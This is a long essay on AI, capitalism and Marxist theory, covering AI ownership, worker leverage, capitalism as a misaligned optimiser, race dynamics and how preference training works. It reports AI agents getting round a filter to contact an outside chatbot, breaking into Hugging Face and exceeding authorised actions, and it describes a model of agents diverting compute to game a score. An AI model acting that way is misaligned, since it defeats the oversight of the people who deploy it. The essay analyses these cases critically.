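Very few companies decide what AI infrastructure gets built. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of this goes on data centres and their equipment. Butterick cites a similar estimate, $700 billion, for AI investment in 2026. The four companies planned to spend roughly thirty times as much in that one year as the €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres that the European Union announced in 2025.

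These figures show who controls investment, not who receives the profit. Millions of people hold shares in these companies through pension funds, but Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. They also report that the Gini coefficient for share ownership is well over 0.9, on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. Private companies, whose shares most people cannot buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Shareholders do not all have an equal say, either. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, so a teacher whose pension fund invests in Meta has no influence on what it builds.

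Concentrated investment doesn't guarantee concentrated profit. If the four companies and their rivals sell similar services, competition may lower prices and give customers much of the gain. The fear that AI owners will live off everyone else like landlords is justified only if they can keep prices well above costs, or if they also own something scarce, such as sites with enough electricity.

### Have rulers with oil money neglected their people?

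Oil states are the best available test of whether governments neglect people whose taxes they do not need. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared revolt. When Oman's sultan took power, he was fighting a Marxist-led rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and he responded with clinics and schools as well as troops.

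Oman's case supports the view that rulers respond to threats, but not that the threat has to be a strike. The Dhofar rebels were mostly herders and villagers, and they threatened the government by fighting a war. Armed revolt offers little hope to workers in a rich country, who would face an army with AI surveillance and drones.

Norway had an established democracy, honest officials and strong unions before it found oil in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money. Researchers disagree about whether oil generally weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil from foreign companies and began keeping the profits. On their account, Norway is an exception because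 its institutions came first. Most rich democracies would be in Norway's position if AI replaced their workers, since their democratic institutions would also have come first.

But no oil state has done without labour. In the Gulf monarchies, migrants do most of the work in private companies and risk deportation if they strike, so the rulers depend on workers who have almost no political rights. Oil workers can be powerful. In late 1978, Iranian strikers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to less than a third of that, which helped to bring down the Shah. Oil states also sell to countries full of wage earners. If AI replaced workers everywhere, there would be no such countries left to sell to, so the comparison with oil may be too optimistic.

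### What leverage would remain?

Voting is probably the most important source of power that does not depend on work. Retired people cannot strike, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. The comparison with workers replaced by AI is imperfect, since most retired people worked for their pensions and younger voters expect to receive one too. Kulveit and colleagues add that government support creates dependence. Paying taxes gives workers some power over the state, but the state would have power over people who relied on it for a share of the income from AI.

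People also have power as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and a boycott can hurt a company badly. But customers need an income, and most people get theirs from work. If the state provided that income instead, people could still punish a single company by buying from a competitor. They could do much less against owners as a group, who might keep the economy going by selling to one another.

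Partial automation can increase the leverage of the workers who remain. Suppose the agency replaces nine of its ten translators, and the law requires the tenth to certify every text. If prices and output stay the same, each day that she refuses to sign costs the owner €2,220, which is ten times €280 in sales, less €400 for materials and €180 for her wage. Before the automation, a one-day strike by her would have cost him €60. She keeps this power only while the law requires certification and the owner cannot hire another certified translator, so she needs an organisation that covers the whole profession.

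In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers this kind of power on a large scale. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off a country's energy supply at a few points, and they used this to win welfare and the right to vote. Oil needed fewer workers, and pipelines and tankers could bypass a strike. Like coal, AI depends on a small number of sites and connections, including chip factories, power lines and data centres. It also resembles oil, because a large data centre needs few permanent staff and its owner can move many tasks to another site within seconds. When thousands of Samsung workers in South Korea went on strike in 2024, the company said that chip production continued as normal.

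AI companies are more vulnerable during construction. Data centres need land, permits, electricians and a lot of electricity, and residents can object before these are in place. By March 2025, local opposition in the United States had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch. These sums are small compared with the companies' spending plans, and a developer can try another county. Such opposition also gives power to residents, who may care more about their electricity bills than about protecting jobs.

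### Refusal

Neo-Luddites want workers to use their leverage while they still have it. Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) argues that Marxists should learn from workers who resisted machines, because such resistance unites workers. The original Luddites did not oppose all technology, and often spared the machines of employers who paid the accepted rates. Dyer-Witheford told Justie that the answer to AI capitalism is "not acceleration but refusal", and pointed to strikes by gig workers and protests by Silicon Valley employees.

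The best argument for this programme concerns timing. If each step in automation weakens the next strike, translators who accept the AI system in return for a pay rise may have no way of defending the rise later. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than hand-loom weavers were.

The main objection to refusing AI is that an agency whose translators refuse the system still has to compete with rivals charging 7 cents a word. Refusal therefore has to cover a whole industry, and for some goods the whole world. Jedlička foresees that AI companies' employees and suppliers, whose income depends on AI's growth, could form a bloc to defend it. Refusing AI altogether would also mean giving up medicines and easier work that many workers want.

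### Taking over automation

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams drew the opposite conclusion in *Inventing the Future* (2015). They wanted the left to demand full automation, a shorter working week and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not. A basic income works like a permanent strike fund, because people who can live without a wage can refuse a bad job. This is a good way to give workers bargaining power, at least while employers still want them. Williams told Kayser-Bril, in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, that the plan would also require popular control of AI, probably through the state or an international institution.

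Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that AI plus a basic income would leave people "entirely disempowered", because the owners would still have the machines. Alaska has paid its residents a small income of this kind, a yearly dividend from its oil fund, since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so. The dividend has still survived, because Alaskans vote and like receiving it. An income from the state seems to last as long as its recipients can punish politicians for cutting it, though they may get less than they were promised.

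Kayser-Bril also doubts that generative AI can replace people on a meaningful scale, though each new model makes that doubt less convincing. Williams and Tobias Woelki, a politician from the German party Die Linke, told him that a left-wing vision of AI must start by recognising that the industry is above all a financial enterprise. Their point is more durable, because a party that took over an AI company would also take on its debts, its electricity contracts and its need for constant new investment.

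### Communist AI

Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors think a change of ownership would come too late, because companies would already have built their commercial priorities into the systems. This view follows Panzieri's argument that capitalist machinery is itself a means of command. A recommendation system designed to keep people watching advertisements, for example, would need a different objective and different data before it could serve any other purpose. They do allow for AI that a communist society would train, develop and limit for its own purposes.

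Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors disagree about what such a society should aim for. He says some of them are interested in a communist transhumanism, which would use technology to change human beings. He leans towards degrowth, meaning less production and a more equal distribution of wealth, because he thinks a socialism committed to endless growth would also end up making people obsolete.

Neither version explains how a movement of people without economic leverage would take power, or how a society that limited its AI would defend itself against one that did not. Dyer-Witheford presents his degrowth proposal as a personal opinion that still needs working out.

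### Public and common ownership

Savage Minds' *The Left and Artificial Intelligence* argues that the left should fight the monopoly over AI, not the technology. One way is for governments, cities or cooperatives to own models and computing centres. In September 2025, for example, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer that anyone may download and change.

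Ownership appeals to workers because it could replace wages as the basis of their claim to income. People who own a share of the computing centres are entitled to part of the centres' earnings, whereas a government can stop a benefit. Public owners could also decide to use better software to shorten working hours.

Apertus shows how hard this is, because it is well behind the best commercial models. A free model is also of limited use to a cooperative that has to rent computers from Amazon to run it. If the state owned the computers as well, citizens would face a government that does not need their work or their taxes, which is the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. Splitting ownership among cities, unions and independent funds would reduce this danger but make it harder to raise enough money. Even under public ownership, it is uncertain whether anyone could control the AI systems themselves.

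### The Chinese state's programme

China's leaders present state-led AI development as an application of Marxism. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its opinions on an "AI Plus" initiative. The document calls for AI to bring a revolutionary leap in the productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production, both terms from Marx's 1859 preface. It aims for more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Marx wrote that social revolution would break the fetters on production, but in the Chinese version the Communist Party removes them through planned reform, so workers do not need to struggle against anyone.

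The best argument for this model is that the state can slow or redirect companies when jobs are at risk. The same document tells officials to assess the danger to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create work. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published as an example in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company broke the law by dismissing a map-data worker because AI had taken over his tasks. Jedlička also thinks the party's control of the economy may help it limit the harm from AI.

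The main objection is that workers have no independent means of making the party do any of this. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982, and the only legal trade union federation answers to the party. Private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build many of the leading models and keep the profits. In 2018, workers at Jasic Technology, a welding equipment maker in Shenzhen, tried to set up their own union. Police detained them along with students from university Marxist societies who had come to support them.

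## Is capitalism itself like a misaligned AI?

When unions, governments or others want to slow AI down, companies say they cannot stop while their rivals carry on. Some critics conclude that capitalism is already the runaway machine that AI researchers fear.

The idea that capital moves by itself comes from Marx, who contrasted two uses of money in *Capital*. A translator sells her work and spends the money on food, which Marx wrote as C–M–C (commodity, money, commodity). The agency's owner starts with money, buys commodities and ends with more money, or M–C–M′. At 7 cents a word, he spends €220 a day on a translator's wage and materials and gets back €280. The translator's circuit ends when she eats the food, but the owner's has no natural end, because €280 differs from €220 only in amount and he can spend it the same way again. Marx wrote that value becomes an "automatic subject" in this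 movement, and he described the capitalist as capital personified, "endowed with consciousness and a will".

The phrase is close to a contradiction, since an automaton has no will. Marx also thought it was fetishism to treat the results of social relations as independent powers, so a Marxist who says that capital "wants" to grow must explain why people act as if it did. Marx's answer was competition, which each capitalist experiences as a law imposed from outside.

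In *Machinic Desire* (1993), the British philosopher Nick Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of human resources. He later treated capitalism and AI as a single process, in which markets reward better information processing and the profits pay for better machines, and he welcomed it. This feedback is real, but feedback alone does not make a system intelligent. In a housing bubble, buyers' expectations of higher prices push prices up, but that does not make the housing market intelligent. Land named no observation that would show whether capitalism is itself an AI or merely produces AI.

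### Chiang's corporations and the paperclip machine

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang popularised the comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with an example from Elon Musk, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reprints. A machine tasked with picking strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could just as well be a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems. He argued that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless maximiser because they are picturing their own way of doing business. The machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense, and Chiang thought corporations lack it too. The people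 who run them have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted the likeness and classed corporations, future AIs, evolution and electoral politics together as non-human optimisers. He noted that Facebook's employees all know that people value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. He rejected Chiang's inference because a resemblance between an existing thing and a predicted one is no evidence that the prediction is false. He added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the worry before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up, so it can't have started with billionaires imagining AI in their own image. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2018)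 made the logical point more briefly, arguing that the existence of capitalism and the absence of superintelligence don't show that only capitalism is dangerous.

Both are right about the inference. Some of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that he was writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI only as a way to examine it. On that reading, the essay makes no mistake about AI, but it also gives no reason to worry less about it.

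Chiang later said that most fears about technology are "fears or anxiety about how capitalism will use technology against us" (NDIAS, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) starts from a similar remark and gives the comparison its most careful Marxist form. Blix and Glimmer write that an oil well, as technology, only makes it possible to pump oil, but as capital it has to pump. The board appears to decide how much to pump, but it would be replaced if it gave up profit. They call this a will without a willer. Language models similarly produce text without an author who means it, and readers can't help imagining one. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people combine the missing willer with the missing author and imagine a machine that speaks and has capital's drive for profit.

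Blix and Glimmer find this picture in Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips. They read it as a story about production for limitless profit in which "superintelligence" gets the blame. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on a limitless goal. He pointed out that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might go on seizing resources to check. The danger in his story comes from great power applied to a goal that leaves out most of what people care about. Blix and Glimmer may well have explained why the story appeals to people who live under capitalism, but a story could appeal for that reason whether or not it is true.

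### Testing the comparison

Written out as an argument, the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition forces firms to pursue profit.
2. Profit is an imperfect proxy for human welfare.
3. The system resists correction when profit and welfare diverge.
4. Capitalism therefore acts like a misaligned optimiser.

In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, a review of Blix and Glimmer's book, Nicolas Villarreal (2025) disputes that competition leaves capitalists no choice. He argues that capitalists who face little competition from one another can decide together not to invest, and he thinks they have done so for decades, letting industry decay. He concedes that the pressure to cut costs and automate remains strong wherever production continues.

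His objection counts more against the claim that capital must always grow than against the claim that firms must seek profit, since owners who close a factory and pay themselves dividends may be getting the best return available. Meta is a better counterexample. Its virtual reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024, and nobody could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg for it, because he controls most of the votes and advertising covered the losses. Competition constrains him far less than it constrains the translation agency at 7 cents a word. The companies building the most advanced AI are somewhere in between, because they have few serious rivals but most depend on outside investors to pay for computers.

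Most economists would agree that profit is an imperfect proxy for human welfare. In the textbook case, markets are competitive, cover everything people value and leave no harm to outsiders, so no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Even then the outcome may be very unequal, because markets respond to what people can pay. When outsiders do bear the harm, the gap between profit and welfare can be enormous. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 and kept selling it after refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year.

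"Misaligned" still describes a company only loosely, because a company that makes money is doing what its shareholders intended and states that goal in its annual report. A misaligned AI is difficult to deal with partly because its developers did not choose its goal and may not know what it is.

Governments did correct the system in the case of leaded petrol, but it took almost a century. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Villarreal's point helps to explain such delays. If capitalists can ignore the drive to accumulate and withhold investment together, governments have reason to fear upsetting them, as Kalecki argued in 1943. Capitalists can then use that freedom to resist reform.

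The usual objection to the comparison is that firms depend on people, who can refuse orders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Some resigned, and the company let the contract lapse. But other firms took on the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Employees can also use this power to remove a restraint. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of not being candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The board was supposed to put the company's mission before its profits, although the dispute may not have been about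 safety.

Even so, capitalism depends on people in a way that a superintelligent AI might not. Firms need living workers and customers, so capitalism would end if it killed everyone. This limit would weaken if AI agents took over the work and the management, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and capitalism and AI could then no longer be ranked as separate dangers.

The comparison therefore holds only loosely. It is useful for showing how a system can do harm that nobody in it wants, and how little it may help that everyone knows about the harm. It cannot show how likely an AI is to acquire a dangerous goal. Whether competition between companies makes AI less safe is a separate question, because it could do so even if capitalism were nothing like an AI.

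### Competition as a cause

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the causal claim in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of Jacobin's winter 2024 issue, for which he spoke or wrote to three dozen people, including Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary for his own readers, Lovely recalls left-wing friends telling him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, which he did not find reassuring. Chiang took the likeness as a reason to worry about capitalism instead of AI, but Lovely worried about both because capitalist firms were building the AI. He also responded to people who say we could simply unplug a dangerous system. By the time an AI could threaten humanity, he argued, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners might fight to keep it running even if the AI did not resist.

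*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, illustrates the mechanism with a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but a winner that takes too few may cause a disaster. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with the hostility between them. It also grows when teams know how far along their rivals are, because a team that is slightly behind can see exactly how much care it would have to give up to win.

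The teams in the model need not be companies. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it was racing the United States, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. This happened even though a government arguably has more reason to be careful than a company, because it suffers more of the harm from a disaster on its own territory. Capitalism adds more competitors and more money to a race that states might run anyway.

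*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the blame on the economic system. It argues that developers can hardly align AI with human wellbeing inside an economy that is not itself aligned with it, and that competition, profit and speed conflict with safety. It also criticises effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants the fastest possible development and trusts markets to steer it. The paper argues for these claims but does not test them. Its claim that building AI in a growth economy would train the AI to pursue exponential growth is doubtful, because developers train language models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. The economy has a clearer influence on which systems companies build, and how quickly.

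Their remedies come from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. Some of these remedies would do much more about a race than others.

O'Neill and colleagues propose that AI systems satisfice, meaning that they meet several minimum standards at once instead of maximising one quantity. A machine with more standards to meet has fewer ways to do harm. But someone still has to think of every standard that matters, and Bostrom's example of a machine that makes a million paperclips and then keeps recounting them shows that a limited goal can also be dangerous.

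They would also turn the core AI laboratories into non-profits under collective ownership, or create an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. OpenAI's history is a warning about the first option. It began as a non-profit in 2015 but set up a profit-seeking arm in 2019 because donations could not pay for the computers it wanted. An international institution would deal with the race more directly, provided the leading countries joined.

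A cap on the energy or computing power that AI may use looks more promising because it limits every developer, whatever their motive. O'Neill and colleagues propose such caps mainly to protect the environment, but a cap would also slow an AI race. They also favour tools that people operate over agents that act by themselves. Customers want these agents, so a company that gave them up alone would lose business to its competitors.

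### What a market does to a misaligned agent

O'Neill and colleagues assume that markets make misalignment worse. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, built a model in which markets can also restrain it.

In the model, every firm hands a fixed amount of computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses part of it for the work the owner wants. It diverts the rest, *b*, to raise a score that is worth nothing to the owner, for example by passing a test of its software without writing software that works. It chooses *b* to maximise

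*m* × profit + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

The weight *ψ* measures how much the agent values the score, and *b*₀ affects how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The remaining term, *m*, is the share of profit that people can expect to keep. It falls below one because diversion can also harm other firms, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If all agents together divert an amount *X*, then

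probability of a common disaster = 1 − e^(−*ξX*),

where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. A disaster destroys part of everyone's income.

Suppose all the agents divert more. Firms have a smaller supply of useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees, and wages fall. With useful AI scarcer and labour cheaper, each further unit of useful work would add more to profit. Since the agents care about profit to some extent, they have a reason to stop diverting. Pinter calls this price discipline. But greater diversion also makes a disaster more likely. A disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so honest work becomes less attractive and the agents divert still more.

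Which effect is stronger can depend on what the agents expect of one another. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster would destroy 99% of income, and the model has three equilibria, with diversion at about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The formula gives a probability of disaster of roughly 14%, 83% or 99%, respectively. The agents have the same goals in all three cases. At 87%, each agent diverts because it expects the others to divert, which would leave little profit to work for.

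In the basic version of the model, owners buy too much AI capacity. Each ignores how its purchase affects wages and the common risk, because one firm's effect is tiny. In a numerical example, human welfare would be highest if all firms together cut their capacity by about 14%, but no firm gains by cutting alone. Spending on checks has a similar problem. If every firm checks its agents more, wages rise and partly undo the benefit, but people are better off if every firm moves a little money from capacity to checks.

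With two industries, the result can reverse. If device makers gain AI capacity, software can become relatively scarce and rise in price, which draws the software firms' agents back to useful work. A charge on AI capacity then helps in one industry and harms in the other, though a small charge on both raised welfare in all 27 variants Pinter tried.

To get realistic numbers, Pinter asked four language models for estimates, three times each. The answers implied that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with at most a 1.3% chance of a common disaster. Two of the models' more pessimistic scenarios put that chance at 68% and 83%. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and the evidence is weak because the low diversion largely reflects the models' own inputs.

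Pinter's results support part of O'Neill and colleagues' argument. Firms that ignore harm to others can invest too much in AI, even though none of them wants an accident. But in Pinter's model, misalignment comes from the agent's own objective, and prices push against it. The model describes firms that use AI, not laboratories racing to build it, so it doesn't show whether competition makes developers release systems too early.

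### The pledge and the pauses of 2026

If competition makes developers careless, we would expect them to weaken their promises when rivals are close, and to stop only briefly or when carrying on would hurt them more than stopping. The events of 2026 are a rough test of this prediction.

The best fit for this comparison is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is unusually direct evidence about motives, because the policy itself makes caution depend on the position of rivals.

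The summer pauses are harder to classify. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models for two weeks. It announced this on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. It began to release its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after that run resumed. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced on 31 August that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These decisions count against the strong claim that no company can stop while others continue, but they are compatible with a weaker one, because the pauses were partial and short and came after accidents.

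On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The company set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards.

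OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the hardest of these events to reconcile with the thesis, because the company held back a nearly finished product in a close race.

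Profit could still explain it, because a business that gives an agent access to its files does not want one that exceeds its instructions. The fault would have harmed OpenAI's customers and perhaps brought lawsuits. In a competitive market, a company loses business much more reliably for harming its own customers than for harming strangers. A stricter test would involve a model that served its customers perfectly but endangered everyone else, and none of the 2026 decisions clearly involved such a model.

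During these events, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Neither company offered to slow down alone. A company caught in a race would behave this way, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much.

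AI company staff had their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which bears out Alexander's remark about Facebook that people inside a company can see a problem the company has no incentive to solve. A letter alone is easy to ignore. Staff could put more pressure on their employers by refusing to train the next model, because experienced AI researchers are scarce. But rivals would be glad to hire them, and a researcher who continues the same work at a competitor has slowed down only the company they left.

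## Whose reason and whose values does AI alignment serve?

If AI companies slowed down and used the time to solve misalignment, their systems would reliably pursue the goals they were given, but someone would still have to choose those goals. Researchers often describe them as "human values" or "what we want", and Marxists ask who "we" are. The Frankfurt School had an older worry about instrumental reason, which means reasoning about how to achieve goals without ever examining the goals themselves.

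### Reason as control

Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in American exile during the Second World War. The first chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, starts with the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who had promised around 1600 that systematic enquiry would make people masters of nature. Horkheimer and Adorno thought that in pursuing this mastery, people had come to equate knowing a thing with knowing how to make it do something, and had grown suspicious of any idea they could not calculate or use. The chapter compares this attitude to that of a dictator, who knows people "to the extent that he can manipulate them". Employers and officials applied the same methods to human beings, and eventually even human rights looked like a superstition because nobody could calculate them.

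This argument is sweeping as history, since it treats Homer, Bacon and the dive bomber as stages of one development. It also gives reformers little to work with, because it traces both vaccines and bombs to the wish to control nature. Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, finds such arguments useful against blind faith in progress but too indiscriminate to guide the reform of technology.

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the school, was more hopeful. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) conceded that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, but he thought this neutrality was part of the problem. A science that describes a world without purposes provides means for almost any purpose, while peace and justice become "matters of preference", so whoever is in charge sets the purposes.

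Elsewhere Marcuse went further and wrote that interests in domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus". *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* applies this passage to AI. One of his examples was the assembly line, where the speed of the belt controls the workers even if the owner doesn't misuse it. Marcuse hoped that a classless society would develop a different science that respected nature's own possibilities instead of treating nature as raw material, but he never made clear how its physics would differ from ours.

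### What belongs to experts and what to everyone

Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's next generation, answered Marcuse in 1968 in the title essay of *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. He distinguished work, in which people look for effective means to an end, from interaction, in which they try to understand one another and agree on rules. Technology belongs to work, so Habermas regarded it as a project of the whole human species and not of one class. He dismissed Marcuse's partnership with nature as romantic, since people cannot reach an agreement with nature. He worried that people would use technical methods to decide questions they ought to settle by discussion.

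Suppose a warehouse has to ship 9,000 parcels on a Sunday. For Habermas, working out how many packers it needs is a technical problem that can be left to a computer, but people should discuss which packers have to give up their Sunday.

Feenberg replies on Marcuse's behalf that the technical part is less neutral than it looks. Efficiency is the ratio of output to input in any society, but people have to decide what counts as output, input and waste before they can calculate it. For example, the number of packers needed depends on how many parcels each can handle in an hour. A packer can handle more if she only has to keep up the pace for one shift than if she has to keep it up for twenty years without injuring her back. This argument is good, and it doesn't depend on Marcuse's idea of a new science.

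Feenberg's own theory, set out in *Critical Constructivism*, is about who gets to make such decisions. He uses the term "operational autonomy" for managers' freedom to make them without answering to the people affected. Managers tend to choose designs that preserve this freedom, so engineers can make a series of sensible choices and still end up with machinery that suits management. Soviet factories had no capitalists but looked much the same, which Feenberg attributes to the Soviet Union importing Western machines and methods, along with their forms of control. Engels's essay *On Authority* suggests a less comfortable explanation. It argues that large-scale work needs fixed hours and a settled way of making decisions, and that individuals have to submit to these whoever owns the factory.

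Feenberg thinks the public can nonetheless change designs. Residents of Flint, Michigan, noticed that their tap water looked and smelled wrong. A scientist tested it and found lead, which turned their complaint into a problem engineers could fix. Similarly, the electric car combines what environmentalists and commuters want. Feenberg puts little faith in the ethics of individual designers, because their employers decide which considerations count. He admits that the public can also be wrong, citing the movement against vaccination.

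### Weizenbaum and Deleuze

Joseph Weizenbaum brought the critique of instrumental reason into computer science. In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which draws on Horkheimer, he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement that people acquire by living a human life.

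John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum found the question obscene. He thought a machine ought not to sentence anyone, even if the answer was "nothing". His argument holds up better than most criticism of 1970s AI because it never relied on computers remaining limited. McCarthy replied in a hostile review that such vague moralising could easily serve an authoritarian. He had a point, since Weizenbaum gave no clear rule for which tasks to keep from machines.

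Weizenbaum also made the political claim that computers had arrived just in time to save banks, armies and welfare offices from having to change. The growing volume of paperwork might otherwise have forced these institutions to decentralise or simplify what they did, but computers let them go on as before at a larger scale.

Critics of AI also borrow the term "societies of control" from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. In a 1990 essay, he argued that these societies were replacing institutions such as the factory and the school, which had confined people and held them all to the same rules. In the new societies, control adjusts continuously to each person. Deleuze described a city where everyone has an electronic card that opens barriers but may not work on a given day or at certain hours. Software that sets a different pay rate for every driver and trip is a fair example of this control,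 because it leaves the drivers no common wage to dispute.

### How preferences become a training signal

Suppose a warehouse worker asks a chatbot what she can do about a manager who changed her shift the night before. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and can answer her in many ways. To make some answers more likely than others, they first choose a set of questions and have the model write at least two answers to each. For the worker's question, answer A advises her to explain her difficulties to the manager, while answer B tells her to check her contract and ask her colleagues whether they have the same problem.

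Paid raters then pick the better answer. They follow guidelines from the company, so the choice is only partly theirs. A guideline against taking sides in workplace disputes favours A, and one that calls for telling users their rights favours B. Whoever writes the guideline has chosen between two ends, probably without seeing it as a decision about class.

Some developers replace many of these ratings with a written set of principles. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, which it calls a constitution, in 2022. A model uses the principles to compare answers, and the developer trains on the results. This moves the choice from the raters to the people who write the principles, and partly to the model that interprets them. One advantage is that outsiders can read and criticise the principles if the company publishes them.

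The next step turns the comparisons into a score. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a reward *r* such that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, A's reward is about 0.85 higher than B's, but the reward does not record why they preferred it. This is what Marcuse meant by values turning into matters of preference, though written principles restore some of the reasons.

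Finally, the developers adjust the first model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the adjusted model gives each answer in proportion to

(how often it gave that answer before) × e^(*r*/*β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model used to give A and B equally often. With *β* at 1, it now gives A 70% of the time, like the raters. With *β* at 0.2, it gives A almost 99% of the time. A disagreement between raters has turned into near-unanimity, and the worker who reads answer A has no way of knowing that anyone preferred B. Developers choose *β* mainly for technical reasons, for example to stop the model from finding nonsense that happens to score well. It is a good illustration of Feenberg's point that technical choices can also settle social ones.

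A business that builds a product on the model makes a further choice when it writes the product's instructions. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank the company's own rules first, then the business's instructions, then the user's. The rules also limit what a business may do to its users. Within those limits, a warehouse that offers the chatbot to its staff could tell it to discuss only how to operate the shift system.

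### Alignment with the owner of a warehouse

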